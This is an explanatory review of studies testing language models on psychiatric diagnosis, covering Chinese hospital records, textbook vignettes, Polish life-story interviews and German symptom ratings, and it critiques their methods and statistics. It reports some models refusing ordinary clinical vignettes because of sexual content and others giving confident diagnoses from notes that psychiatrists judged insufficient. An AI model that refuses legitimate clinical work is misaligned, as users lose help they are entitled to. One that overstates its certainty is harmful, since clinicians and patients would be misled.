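The models received each patient's sex, age, main complaint, medical history and psychiatric examination, as the attending psychiatrist had written them at admission. The examination described the patient's appearance, mood, thinking, cognition and insight. The researchers deleted the name of the admission diagnosis but otherwise left the text unchanged. They gave the models no laboratory results, prescription lists or notes from later in the stay.

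In January 2025, the researchers ran three models on these texts: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0, and GLM-4-Plus from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They used a single-sentence prompt in Chinese to request the most likely diagnosis.

The reference was the discharge diagnosis, which a senior physician had confirmed. Because the models answered in free text, pairs of psychiatrists marked every answer without knowing which model had written it. An exact ICD-10 match earned 2 points, a close answer 1, and anything else 0. The markers' kappa was 0.82, which shows that they applied the marking scheme consistently but doesn't measure how reliable the discharge diagnoses were.

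### Strict and lenient scoring

Under strict scoring, only the 2-point answers count as correct. GPT-4.0 reached 71.7%, GLM-4-Plus 69.3% and GPT-3.5 68.8%.

Lenient scoring also accepts the 1-point answers. A model earned one point for writing "mood disorder" for a patient with a manic episode, writing "anxiety disorder" for one with generalised anxiety disorder, or confusing schizotypal disorder (F21) with schizophrenia (F20). Accepting these answers raises GPT-4.0's accuracy to 88%. This figure might be useful to a clinician who wants to know roughly what kind of problem a patient has, but the strict figure is more relevant to one who needs an ICD-10 diagnosis.

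| Block | Patients | GPT-4.0, strict | GLM-4-Plus, strict | GPT-3.5, strict | GPT-4.0, lenient F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0 Organic | 597 | 66% | 70% | 57% | 0.915 |
| F1 Substance use | 243 | 86% | 85% | 75% | 0.926 |
| F2 Schizophrenia and related | 2,470 | 77% | 77% | 74% | 0.929 |
| F3 Mood | 3,646 | 75% | 71% | 73% | 0.881 |
| F4 Neurotic and stress-related | 1,991 | 68% | 64% | 69% | 0.872 |
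| F5 Eating, sleep and similar | 70 | 69% | 71% | 59% | 0.621 |
| F6 Personality | 86 | 69% | 42% | 23% | 0.626 |
| F7 Intellectual disability | 177 | 69% | 74% | 47% | 0.890 |
| F8 Developmental | 8 | 100% | 75% | 88% | 0.471 |
| F9 Childhood onset | 635 | 45% | 44% | 47% | 0.733 |

The models differed most on personality disorders, which GPT-3.5 tended to label as mood disorders. In the three large blocks, their scores were within a few points of each other. GPT-3.5 was already an old model in January 2025, yet it trailed GPT-4.0 by only three points overall. This may be because the scores depended on things a better model could not change, such as facts missing from the notes or clues so plain that all three models could use them.

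Accuracy also varied little between the six centres. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the models relied on core symptoms rather than local writing habits, and suggest that hospitals may not need to adapt such tools to their own records. But all six centres recorded the psychiatric examination in a standardised format, so the study could not show how accurate a model would be on notes laid out differently.

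### How eight patients move an average

The F8 block, which includes childhood autism, had only eight patients. GPT-4.0 identified all of them, so its recall was 1.00. Its precision was 0.308, so it put about 26 patients in the block and was wrong about 18 of them. Most of the 18 had a disorder from F9, such as hyperkinetic disorder, and the rest mostly had an intellectual disability. The model wrongly gave an F8 diagnosis to fewer than 0.2% of the patients without one, but its precision was low because true cases were even rarer than these errors.

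The F1 score combines the two figures:

2 × 0.308 × 1.00 / (0.308 + 1.00) = 0.471.

This poor score has almost no effect on a weighted average, which weights each block's F1 by its number of patients. GPT-4.0's lenient average is 0.881 by this method. A macro average counts all ten blocks equally, so each patient in F8 counts as much as 456 patients with mood disorders. The weighted average shows how well the model does on the typical patient in these hospitals, but it can hide poor results on rare disorders, which the macro average reveals.

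The macro averages in the paper are wrong. The paper reports 0.655 for GPT-4.0, but the ten F1 scores in the same table average 0.786. GPT-3.5's average should be 0.697, not 0.410. These errors change the ranking. GLM-4-Plus leads clearly in the printed averages, with 0.712, but the correct averages are almost equal, at 0.786 for GPT-4.0 and 0.783 for GLM-4-Plus.

The printed values match the sum of the ten scores divided by 12 for GPT-4.0, 17 for GPT-3.5 and 11 for GLM-4-Plus. Perhaps the software counted each answer outside the ten blocks as an extra category with a score of zero. The paper's second set of macro averages, which leaves out F8, is correct, at 0.821 for GPT-4.0, 0.806 for GLM-4-Plus and 0.745 for GPT-3.5.

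There is at least one other error. GLM-4-Plus's recall for F9 is listed as 0.960, but the markers judged only 57% of its answers for those patients right or partly right. Its precision is listed as 0.576, so the two figures were probably swapped. Swapping them doesn't change the F1 score.

### Why did accuracy rise with age?

GPT-4.0 was right for 61% of patients aged 17 or under, 70% of those aged 18 to 35, 75% of those aged 36 to 59, and 79% of those aged 60 or over. Accuracy rose more with age for GLM-4-Plus, from 54% to 80%. Sun and colleagues suggest that older patients have more stable symptoms, longer histories and more complete records, while adolescents' symptoms fluctuate more.

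The mix of disorders may explain much of the accuracy gap between adolescents and young adults. All three models did badly on F9, whose disorders begin in childhood. If all 635 F9 patients were under 18, GPT-4.0 was right for 863 of the other 1,246 adolescents, or 69%, nearly the same as for young adults. Excluding F9 patients in the same way removes most of the gap for GPT-3.5 but only about a third of it for GLM-4-Plus. Some F9 patients may have been adults, which would make the effect smaller.

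Case mix is a less obvious explanation for GPT-4.0's high scores on the oldest patients, since the model did worse than average on organic disorders such as dementia. These patients' longer histories could have helped by mentioning more of the drugs that earlier doctors had prescribed, which may have hinted at those doctors' diagnoses.

### What the notes gave away

The researchers left drug names in the text. Psychiatrists use lithium mainly for bipolar disorder and clozapine mainly for schizophrenia that has not responded to other drugs. A model can therefore predict the diagnosis from a phrase like "took lithium for six years" without using any symptoms. This leakage would raise the score most in F2 and F3, the two largest blocks.

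Sun and colleagues concede that mentions of lithium and clozapine may have inflated accuracy in some categories, but they think the overall effect was probably limited. They read some of the correctly and incorrectly classified cases and found no phrases or drugs that consistently pointed to one diagnosis. Most of the drugs in those cases, such as antidepressants, appeared in patients with many different disorders.

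They may be right, but reading a selection of cases cannot establish it. The researchers recommend that future studies test it directly by masking the drug names, running the models again and measuring how far accuracy falls.

A subtler kind of leakage comes from the psychiatrist who wrote the note. Doctors usually have a diagnosis in mind by the time they write up an admission, and it influences what they ask and record. If a doctor suspects schizophrenia, the note may report that the patient "hears two voices discussing her" and "denies elated mood". The ICD-10 rules require both facts, and the model receives them because a psychiatrist already knew they mattered. Deleting the diagnosis from such a note does not remove the clinical reasoning that went into it. The researchers accept that the way a doctor tells the history may hint at a diagnosis.

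The same problem is worse in coding studies. In *Evaluating Enhanced LLMs for Precise Mental Health Diagnosis from Clinical Notes*, Boggavarapu, Srivastava and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024 on 50 notes from Illinois. The notes included the clinician's own assessment and plan, and the model drew on keywords from that part.

The task in the Chinese study was made harder because the models saw only the admission note, while the doctors who made the discharge diagnosis had also observed the patient for the whole stay. If a patient arrived with depression and became manic in the second week, a model that answered "depressive episode" would be marked wrong against the discharge diagnosis, even if it had read the note correctly. The study offers no way to tell how often this happened or whether it outweighed the leakage.

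### Is 71.7% good?

The study had no human comparison, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The admission diagnosis, which was originally in the records, would have been a useful one. If it matched the discharge diagnosis in 90% of cases, a model that scored 71.7% would add little, but if it matched in 70%, the model would have done as well as a psychiatrist who had met the patient. Some of the model's answers counted as errors may also be diagnoses that another psychiatrist would have made.

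The sample was also easier than the hospitals' full caseload. The researchers screened 12,819 records and excluded 2,896 (23%) because they were incomplete or the diagnosis was unclear. This was reasonable, because a model's answer can't be scored without a clear diagnosis to compare it with. But psychiatrists might most want a second opinion on patients whose diagnosis is unclear. If GPT-4.0 had matched the eventual diagnosis in half of the excluded cases, its overall accuracy would have been 67%.

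The study also scored only the main diagnosis. A patient with depression and alcohol dependence counted as having only one of them, and a model got no credit for identifying both. The researchers say the single diagnosis reflects routine practice, but agree that future studies should allow several.

The study also did not test whether the models can apply ICD-10. The prompt did not mention ICD-10 or include its codes or criteria. The models named a disorder, and the markers then decided whether it matched. The researchers wanted to measure each model's baseline ability under identical conditions, and they argue that a doctor would probably ask in much the same way. When they asked the models to reason step by step in a pilot on 200 cases, exact matches rose by two to three percentage points. That is about five patients, too few to show whether the longer prompt helps.

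*PsychBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did include ICD-10 in the prompt. It gave 16 models 300 cases from three Chinese centres, with a list of 77 ICD-10 diagnoses, and asked for the precise code. GPT-4 scored highest, at 56%, and the average was 48.5%. These scores were lower than those in the six-centre study. The list of codes may be one reason, because the models had to specify the subtype, such as first or recurrent depression, and could not rely on a marker to accept a broader term. But the cases and marking also differed between the two studies.

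Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their scores in this study. The researchers reviewed the errors and attributed 64% to misjudged symptoms, such as missed psychosis or confusion between the depressive and manic signs of bipolar disorder. They attributed another 18% to misreading the course of the illness, often by mistaking a recurrent depression for a first episode, and 11% to misjudging severity.

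### Choosing among 76 disorders

*MentalSeek-Dx* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group of Chinese researchers, introduced a test called MentalDx Bench, built from 712 hospital records. A team of 12 psychiatrists relabelled the records under ICD-11, so the test does not rely on the hospital's diagnoses. Two senior psychiatrists independently gave each record a broad category, such as mood disorders, and a specific disorder, such as bipolar type II disorder. Their agreement (kappa) was above 0.8, and they settled disagreements in consensus meetings.

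The records contained the complaint, history, examination and test results. The models also received a list of the 16 categories and 76 disorders and had to choose one of each.

| Model | Right category | Right disorder | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.7% | 29.9% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 83.1% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.2% | 54.5% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.4% | 55.2% | 54.5% |
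| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.8% | 59.7% | 58.1% |
| MentalSeek-Dx, 7 billion parameters | 82.6% | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| MentalSeek-Dx, 14 billion parameters | 84.0% | 70.1% | 69.4% |

The general-purpose models usually found the right category but often chose the wrong disorder within it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on anxiety disorders (89%) and obsessive-compulsive disorders (88%), but it named the right disorder for only 39 of 97 patients with mood disorders and 22 of 64 with schizophrenia or a related psychosis. On 11 records, it chose the right disorder but put it in the wrong category, although each disorder on the list belongs to only one.

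These results look far worse than those of the six-centre study, where an older model scored above 75% in both F2 and F3. Much of the difference probably arises because the researchers here balanced their sample across disorders, so that rare ones would be well represented. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with psychosis, of whom 80 have schizophrenia. A model that always answers "schizophrenia" will be right for 80 of them. In a sample containing 20 patients with each of five psychotic disorders, the same model will be right for only 20. High accuracy on a hospital's usual mix of patients can therefore hide an inability to tell similar disorders apart.

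Although relabelling made the reference diagnoses more consistent, MentalDx Bench shares some weaknesses with the larger study. Psychiatrists wrote the original records, so the notes may still reflect their first impressions. The researchers also left out patients with more than one disorder, incomplete assessments or an ambiguous conclusion. The labels follow ICD-11, not ICD-10.

To find out why the models failed, the 12 psychiatrists each reviewed 30 wrong answers, 360 in all. They classed 25% as wrong inferences, 22% as identification failures and 21% as omitted symptoms. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, overlooked several earlier hospital stays for depression. Sun, Yang and colleagues conclude that general models link symptoms directly to labels, while psychiatrists form several hypotheses and rule them out. The review only partly supports this conclusion,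 because the psychiatrists saw only wrong answers and could not tell whether the models reasoned differently when they were right. A model's written explanation also may not accurately describe how it reached its answer.

### Training a model to rule out alternatives

The group then trained two small models, called MentalSeek-Dx, to diagnose in stages. They started from Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, and trained on 15,000 further hospital cases that did not overlap with the test. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, labelled the cases. It first chose one of the 16 categories by comparing each case with their definitions, then chose a disorder using the diagnostic criteria for that category. Finally, it rewrote the case to fit the criteria for that disorder more closely.

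The researchers turned these cases into worked examples that match the patient's symptoms to a category, list candidate disorders, and then compare the candidates and select one. The small models learned to imitate these examples and were then trained further through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and adjusts the model to favour higher-scoring ones. A model earned rewards for choosing the right category, ranking the right disorder among its top four candidates, and giving the right final diagnosis. The ranking reward was 1 for first place, 0.75 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.25 for fourth. The category reward had the most weight early in training, and the weight later shifted towards the other two.

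Sun, Yang and colleagues measured how much each stage of training improved accuracy. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model got both the category and the disorder right in 24.7% of cases. Training on the cases without the three steps raised this to 46.9%, and including the steps raised it to 64.5%. Reinforcement learning increased it to 67.3%, and shifting the rewards during training increased it to 69.4%. The final model matched both labels on 80 more records than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

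The three-step examples therefore made a large difference, but it is less clear that MentalSeek-Dx reasons better than Claude. Its training cases had labels based on the ICD-11 criteria, while the general models were given only a list of category names. Some of its lead may come from learning how these categories apply to Chinese hospital notes. Giving Claude or GPT-5.1 the same criteria in the prompt would help show whether the lead comes from this knowledge or from better reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 also rewrote the training cases to fit their labels, so MentalSeek-Dx may have seen too few of the cases that psychiatrists find hardest, which don't fit a category neatly.

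### When the record does not support a diagnosis

Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, tested whether models recognise when a record contains too little information to support a diagnosis, a question the Chinese studies had largely left out. They used 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, translated into English. They discarded the hospital's diagnoses because the treating doctors had met the patients and may have known things the notes did not contain. Instead, two psychiatrists read the anonymised notes and decided whether each supported a diagnosis and, if so, which ICD-10 code applied. A third settled disagreements.

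The first two psychiatrists agreed that 81% of the notes were sufficient and 9% were not, and disagreed on the other 10%. When both considered a note sufficient, they chose the same full code in 80% of cases and the same block in 90%.

The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When given the complete note and told to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient, most models still gave a diagnosis for more than 60% of the notes that the psychiatrists considered insufficient. Prompts that encouraged caution reduced these diagnoses but also led models to decline cases that the psychiatrists could diagnose.

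In another condition, the models received the note in up to five parts, starting with the symptoms at admission. After each part, the model could give a diagnosis, ask for more information or decline. The psychiatrists had marked the earliest point at which a diagnosis was justified. The models often gave a diagnosis before that point and rarely asked for more information unless the prompt suggested it. Their early diagnoses were also less accurate than those they made on time. The plain prompt in the six-centre study encourages the same behaviour, because it asks for the most likely diagnosis and does not mention waiting.

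### How current is the evidence?

Research on patient records lags well behind the development of language models. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) identified 66 studies of general-purpose models in a search up to March 2026. Only 22 used existing patient data, seven collected new data, and 37 relied on written cases or simulations.

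One meta-analysis could combine results on screening and diagnosis only for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and only by pooling studies of depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and suicide risk. GPT-4's average sensitivity was 0.83, but the studies varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a sensitivity anywhere from 0.02 to 1.00.

No study of psychiatric diagnosis from patient records appears to have tested GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, the leading model families at the end of 2026. The most recent models in the studies above are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the largest ICD-10 study used models that were already outdated when it was published. Newer models may well score higher on the same records, but their scores would be just as hard to interpret unless the study masked drug names and compared the models with humans.

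## How do models compare with clinicians on written cases and interviews?

The largest study of patient records did not compare the models with clinicians, but several studies of written cases and recorded interviews did. In most of them, the best models scored at least as high as the average clinician. Their lead was largest on short published cases and much smaller on material closer to what a psychiatrist hears in practice. On vignettes of obsessive-compulsive disorder, chatbots scored about 15 percentage points above the best group of human readers. On symptom ratings from an interview, the best models scored four points above the average clinician but five points below the clinicians' pooled answers.

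### Textbook cases

A vignette is a written case description made for teaching or testing. Its writer usually knows the diagnosis and chooses the facts that lead to it.

In one early test, D'Souza and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the vignettes from the textbook *100 Cases in Psychiatry*. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-Based Large Language Models* (Fong, Carollo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans for 61 of the 100.

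About a year later, chatbots outperformed clinicians on a narrower task, recognising obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Large language models outperform mental and medical health care professionals* (Kim, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 on 19 vignettes of the disorder from five earlier surveys. The chatbots ranked it first in 49 of 51 answers (96%). In the original surveys, doctoral trainees in psychology had recognised it 81.5% of the time, members of the American Psychological Association 61%, and primary care doctors 50%. The association's members recognised it 84% of the time when the vignette described fear of contamination, but only 23% when it described obsessions about sexual orientation. Most of the chatbots' answers on the sexual orientation vignettes were correct.

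The 96% excludes six attempts in which ChatGPT-4 or Gemini Pro refused to answer because the case had sexual content. If these count as misses, the chatbots were right in 49 of 57 attempts, or 86%. The task was also easier because all seven comparison cases described mood disorders, anxiety disorders or post-traumatic stress disorder. A model that answered "obsessive-compulsive disorder" whenever a case mentioned an obsession would have done very well. None of the comparison cases described schizophrenia, although 41% of doctors in the ICD-10 survey by Boberg and colleagues diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder in a case whose reference diagnosis was schizophrenia.

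*Promises and pitfalls of large language models in psychiatric diagnosis* (Bang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with 11 psychiatry residents in Seoul in February 2024, using 21 cases from a published DSM-5-TR casebook. GPT-4 reached a weighted F1 score of 63% and the residents 47%. But in 30% of its answers, GPT-4 combined diagnoses that exclude each other, such as major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder. The residents did this in less than 1% of theirs. For Marta, the equivalent would be a diagnosis of both F32 and F31, which the ICD-10 hierarchy rules out. A longer list of diagnoses is more likely to include the reference diagnosis, so answers that no psychiatrist could use may have raised GPT-4's recall while lowering its precision.

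### Two generations of GPT

Fong and colleagues then compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, on 46 anonymised cases, 43 of them in Italian. Psychiatrists at university hospitals had diagnosed the patients. The researchers used Google's Gemini to convert each case into two formats, a narrative in full sentences and an outline with headings and bullet points, and checked the conversions by hand.

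Both models received each version three times with each of three prompts. The simple prompt asked for one DSM-5 diagnosis with supporting references. The likelihood prompt asked for possible diagnoses with percentages, and the acting prompt told the model to play a clinical psychologist and rank the alternatives. Two psychologists gave each main diagnosis 1 point if it matched the psychiatrist's, 0.5 if it was closely related and 0 if it was completely different.

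| Prompt | GPT-3.5, narrative | GPT-3.5, outline | GPT-5.1, narrative | GPT-5.1, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Likelihood | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Acting | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-3.5 in every condition. The choice of prompt had a small but statistically significant effect on GPT-3.5, which did best with the simple prompt. It had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. Both models scored higher on narratives than on outlines with all three prompts, but Fong and colleagues found no significant effect of format for either model.

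These scores include partial credit, so a model could average 0.90 by getting 37 of the 46 cases (about 80%) right and coming close on the other nine. The significance test that compared the two models is less reliable than it looks, because it treated 828 pairs of answers as independent observations when they came from only 46 patients.

The study shows clear progress from one model to the other, but not how either compares with a clinician, because no clinician diagnosed the same vignettes. GPT-5.1 also scored so close to the maximum that, as the researchers acknowledge, the vignettes may be too easy to reveal differences between prompts. The vignettes would probably be no better at distinguishing between the stronger models released since.

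### Two cases that most experts missed

In *Diagnosing schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, Raballo, Ravenda and Mira (2025) tested nine models on the two schizophrenia-spectrum cases from the study by Urkin and colleagues, in which only ten of 30 leading specialists diagnosed both correctly. The researchers prompted the models to reason step by step and gave them no list of possible diagnoses.

Six of the models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, got both cases right. Three open models small enough to run on an ordinary computer correctly diagnosed the first patient, whose symptoms were conspicuous, but mistook the second patient's subtler illness for a depressive disorder. Raballo and colleagues conclude that the larger models perform like the best third of the experts.

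Two cases are too few to support that conclusion. A model that correctly diagnoses 70% of such patients will get two out of two about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The six perfect scores are not independent confirmations, because the models were trained on much of the same text and probably share many strengths and weaknesses.

Both cases also had the same answer. With no patient from outside the schizophrenia spectrum, the test could not measure specificity, and a model that suggested schizophrenia for every patient would have scored 100%. The small models' mistake on the second case shows that the cases weren't trivial, but it doesn't show how often the larger models suggest schizophrenia for patients who don't have it.

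The answers were also public. Urkin and colleagues published their study in an open-access journal in 2024, so it could be in the training data of later models. The other vignette studies have the same problem because they drew on casebooks and earlier surveys. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether a model diagnosed a case or remembered the answer.

A vignette, like an admission note, reflects the judgement of the clinician who selected the facts, even when it describes a real patient. It is usually tidier, too. A patient's "I couldn't be bothered with anything" becomes "loss of interest", for example, and the vignette often resembles the textbook descriptions that a language model learned from.

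### Seven life stories

Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns vs. Patients*, used patients' own words instead of clinicians' summaries. Researchers had asked people at a psychiatric hospital in Międzyrzecz, Poland, to tell the story of their lives in interviews of 50 to 70 minutes. The comparison used seven Polish transcripts, totalling almost 28,000 words. Three came from patients with borderline personality disorder, three from patients with narcissistic personality disorder and one from a healthy volunteer. Two psychiatrists and two psychologists had confirmed each patient's diagnosis, and the researchers classified the patients under ICD-10.

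Three psychiatrists and three psychotherapists, with an average of 18.5 years of experience, read the transcripts without knowing the diagnoses. Sixteen models did the same, three times each. The readers named a personality disorder or "no disorder", rated its severity from 0 to 3, gave a confidence level and explained the decision. One expert rated only severity, so the experts' diagnostic results below come from the other five.

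| Reference diagnosis | Experts' correct answers | Models' correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 10 of 15 (67%) | 141 of 144 (98%) |
| Narcissistic | 5 of 15 (33%) | 5 of 144 (3%) |
| Healthy | 3 of 5 (60%) | 42 of 48 (88%) |
| All | 18 of 35 (51%) | 188 of 336 (56%) |

Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 15 of its 21 answers correct (71%), which makes the models look far ahead of the experts. Twelve of the 16 models scored 12 out of 21 (57%), the score a model gets if it always recognises the borderline patients and the healthy volunteer but never the narcissistic patients. Gemini 3 Pro also recognised one of the narcissistic patients in all three runs, which added three correct answers and accounts for its 14-point lead over most other models. Comparing the best of 16 models with the average of five experts also favours the models. The average across all the models was only five points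 above the experts' average.

The models did well with borderline patients, but they gave the diagnosis too often. All of the experts' borderline diagnoses were correct, while 27% of the models' were wrong. The models also diagnosed avoidant personality disorder 54 times, although none of the seven people had it. GPT-4o wrongly called patients healthy ten times.

The experts agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.11. The clinicians who made the reference diagnoses had met the patients, first as outpatients and then in hospital, and could ask them anything. The experts had only a life story from an interview that was not designed to check diagnostic criteria, and some of them wrote that it did not contain enough information. Their low score may therefore partly reflect gaps in the transcripts.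 The models gave diagnoses despite having the same gaps in their information.

### Why did the models miss narcissism?

The ICD-10 reference is weaker for the patients with narcissistic personality disorder than for those with borderline personality disorder, which has its own code (F60.31) and description. ICD-10 lists narcissistic personality disorder under F60.8, "other specific personality disorders", and the clinical manual does not describe it. Drożdż and colleagues give no code for the narcissistic patients. The prompt didn't specify a classification either, so the models could have used the DSM-5 category, which has full criteria.

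Drożdż and colleagues suspect that the models avoided the word "narcissist". Developers train chatbots to be agreeable, and the word is an insult in everyday speech, so a model may be less likely to apply it to someone telling their own story. The severity ratings fit this idea, because the models seem to have detected how disturbed the narcissistic patients were while giving them another diagnosis. They chose the right severity for these patients 41% of the time, almost as often as for borderline patients (45%) and more often than the experts did (22%).

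But a reader can see that someone is seriously unwell without knowing what is wrong. The models may have confused narcissistic vulnerability with the fear of rejection typical of avoidant personality disorder. The experts had no such training and still missed two-thirds of the narcissistic diagnoses. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving the models a list of disorders to choose from, or by describing narcissism in neutral language and asking whether the description fits.

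### Explaining the diagnosis

The experts' explanations were short and often tentative. Two experts copied passages from the transcripts instead of writing a justification, and a third declined to justify low-confidence diagnoses. The models always wrote long, confident explanations. On a scale from 1 ("guessing") to 4 ("completely certain"), the models rated their confidence in the diagnosis at 2.9 on average, compared with 2.5 for the experts. The experts chose "guessing" for 19% of their diagnoses, while the models never chose it.

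Drożdż and colleagues looked for words that either the experts or the models used disproportionately often. The experts wrote more about the patient's self-image, relationships and sense of time. The models more often used "patterns", "violence" and adjectives that grade or classify, such as "persistent", "rigid" and "chronic". The models' wording matches the way diagnostic manuals describe personality disorders. Some of the contrast may arise because the experts wrote more briefly.

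The models' explanations are also weak evidence of how they reached their diagnoses. The prompt asked for the diagnosis first, so an explanation written afterwards can't have influenced it, although some of the reasoning models worked through the case before answering. Llama 3.3 tied for third place on the combined score for diagnosis and severity, even though its explanations contained grammatical errors and made-up Polish words.

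### One hundred symptoms

Before choosing a diagnosis, a psychiatrist has to decide which symptoms the patient has. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) tested this step separately, using the AMDP system, a list of 100 defined symptoms that is widely used in German-speaking psychiatry.

A trained actor improvised three interviews of about half an hour with psychiatrists, playing a patient with depression, mania or schizophrenia. At three German hospitals, 108 clinicians watched one or more of the videos and marked each symptom as absent, present or not assessable. Most were residents, and their median experience in psychiatry was three years. Ten models rated the same symptoms from transcripts. The reference ratings came from three senior psychiatrists who train others in the AMDP system.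 They rated each video independently and then discussed it until they agreed, which took about three hours per video.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did best. For the scores below, the prompt included the AMDP definitions, and each model's final answer was the majority of three attempts. The last row shows the accuracy of the clinicians' most common answer to each item, calculated from the published error counts.

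| | Depression | Mania | Schizophrenia | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, transcript | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, transcript | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Average clinician, video | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Clinicians' most common answer | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

GPT-5.1 did better than 64% of the clinicians overall, but its lead over the average clinician was not statistically significant in any of the three interviews after correction for multiple tests. The clinicians' most common answer did better than GPT-5.1 in all three. Combining dozens of clinicians' ratings cancels out many errors because individual clinicians make different mistakes. Combining three attempts by the same model cancels out fewer because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

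Lenz and colleagues warn that choosing the best of ten models and several set-ups on the same three interviews inflates the chosen model's score. With only one interview per disorder, the study also can't show whether schizophrenia is harder to rate in general or only in this performance. The clinicians found the actor less authentic in the schizophrenia role than in the other two.

Symptom definitions raised the scores of the two leading models from 0.70 to 0.72 but lowered the average for all ten from 0.63 to 0.61. Some of the weaker models did much worse with the definitions. If the same holds for diagnostic criteria, adding the ICD-10 text to a prompt won't reliably improve a model's diagnoses.

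### Absent or not assessable?

Marking a symptom "absent" rather than "not assessable" can change a diagnosis. If nobody asks Marta whether she has ever been elated, a rater who marks past mania "absent" will diagnose a depressive episode (F32). A rater who marks it "not assessable" knows that bipolar disorder (F31) is still possible and that someone should ask her about it.

GPT-5.1 and the clinicians tended to err in different directions. The table compares the model's 84 errors on the 300 ratings with the 69 errors in the clinicians' most common answers.

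| Senior psychiatrists' rating | Incorrect rating | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Present | 9 | 14 |
| Absent | Not assessable | 28 | 3 |
| Present | Absent | 5 | 6 |
| Present | Not assessable | 9 | 2 |
| Not assessable | Absent | 23 | 28 |
| Not assessable | Present | 10 | 16 |

The clinicians were more inclined than GPT-5.1 to infer symptoms, incorrectly rating them "present" 30 times, compared with 19 for the model. Nearly two-thirds of the clinicians' errors came from rating something that the senior psychiatrists considered unratable. GPT-5.1 also did this in 33 of its 84 errors, but its typical mistake was to mark a symptom as unratable when the senior psychiatrists considered it absent.

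This caution seems to conflict with the Polish study, where the models never withheld a diagnosis, and with the Romanian records, where they often diagnosed from insufficient notes. The instructions probably explain some of the difference. Lenz and colleagues gave the models a "not assessable" option for each symptom and told them to rely only on the text. The Polish prompt included a "no disorder" option but nothing equivalent to "not assessable".

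Models sometimes overrate symptoms. In another 2026 study, researchers at Oxford and King's College London used 11 models to assess psychosis risk from interview transcripts, and some identified people at high risk with about 80% accuracy (Bowthorpe, 2026, *AI could speed up psychosis assessment process, says study*). Most of the errors in that study involved treating ordinary experiences as signs of illness.

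High reliability on total scores can also hide errors on individual symptoms. *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* (2026) compares GPT-4o with expert raters on the Hamilton scale, a 21-item measure of depression severity, using transcripts of ten acted interviews. On total scores, GPT-4o's reliability was 0.97 and the experts' was 0.99, where 1 is perfect. But the experts did significantly better on ten of the items, and GPT-4o tended to overrate insomnia. Errors on items can cancel out in the total, but an ICD-10 diagnosis depends on whether particular symptoms are present. Marta has five symptoms, the minimum for a moderate episode in the clinical guidelines, including disturbed sleep. If she slept normally and a model wrongly recorded disturbed sleep, it would rate a mild episode as moderate.

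### Could a model settle disagreements?

Because GPT-5.1 and the clinicians made partly different errors, Lenz and colleagues simulated using the model as a tie-breaker. They formed 2,091 pairs of clinicians who had rated the same video. Paired clinicians disagreed on 35.5% of ratings, and the researchers compared three ways of choosing a final answer in these cases.

| Tie-breaker | Depression | Mania | Schizophrenia |
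|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice between the two clinicians | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Board-certified clinician | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

The model did much better than the random choice, but that is a very weak baseline. When two clinicians disagree, at most one can be right, so picking between them at random is correct at most half the time on average. Any third rater with reasonable judgement would probably do better, but the simulation did not include a third early-career clinician to show by how much.

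Board-certified clinicians are a more demanding comparison. GPT-5.1 was slightly more accurate than they were on the depression and mania videos, but only eight or nine of them had rated each one. They beat the model on the schizophrenia video, which only three of them had rated. The simulation also assumes that both clinicians accept the third rating without discussion, whereas real colleagues might persuade each other or ignore the model when it is right.

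### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript records the patient's words but not their tone of voice, facial expression, posture or movement. Some of the signs in ICD-10 are largely visible or audible. Blunted emotional responses and catatonic behaviour, such as holding a rigid posture, count towards a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and the research criteria for depression include agitation or slowing that other people can observe.

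Nine of the 100 AMDP symptoms depend on observation in this way, including blunted affect, restlessness and mannerisms. GPT-5.1 marked them as not assessable 63% of the time, while "not assessable" was never the clinicians' most common answer. In the schizophrenia interview, the model got all nine wrong. Leaving these items out would raise its accuracy by six percentage points for schizophrenia, five for mania and four for depression. The missing video explains some of the model's errors, but most errors concerned symptoms that a rater could in principle judge from the words.

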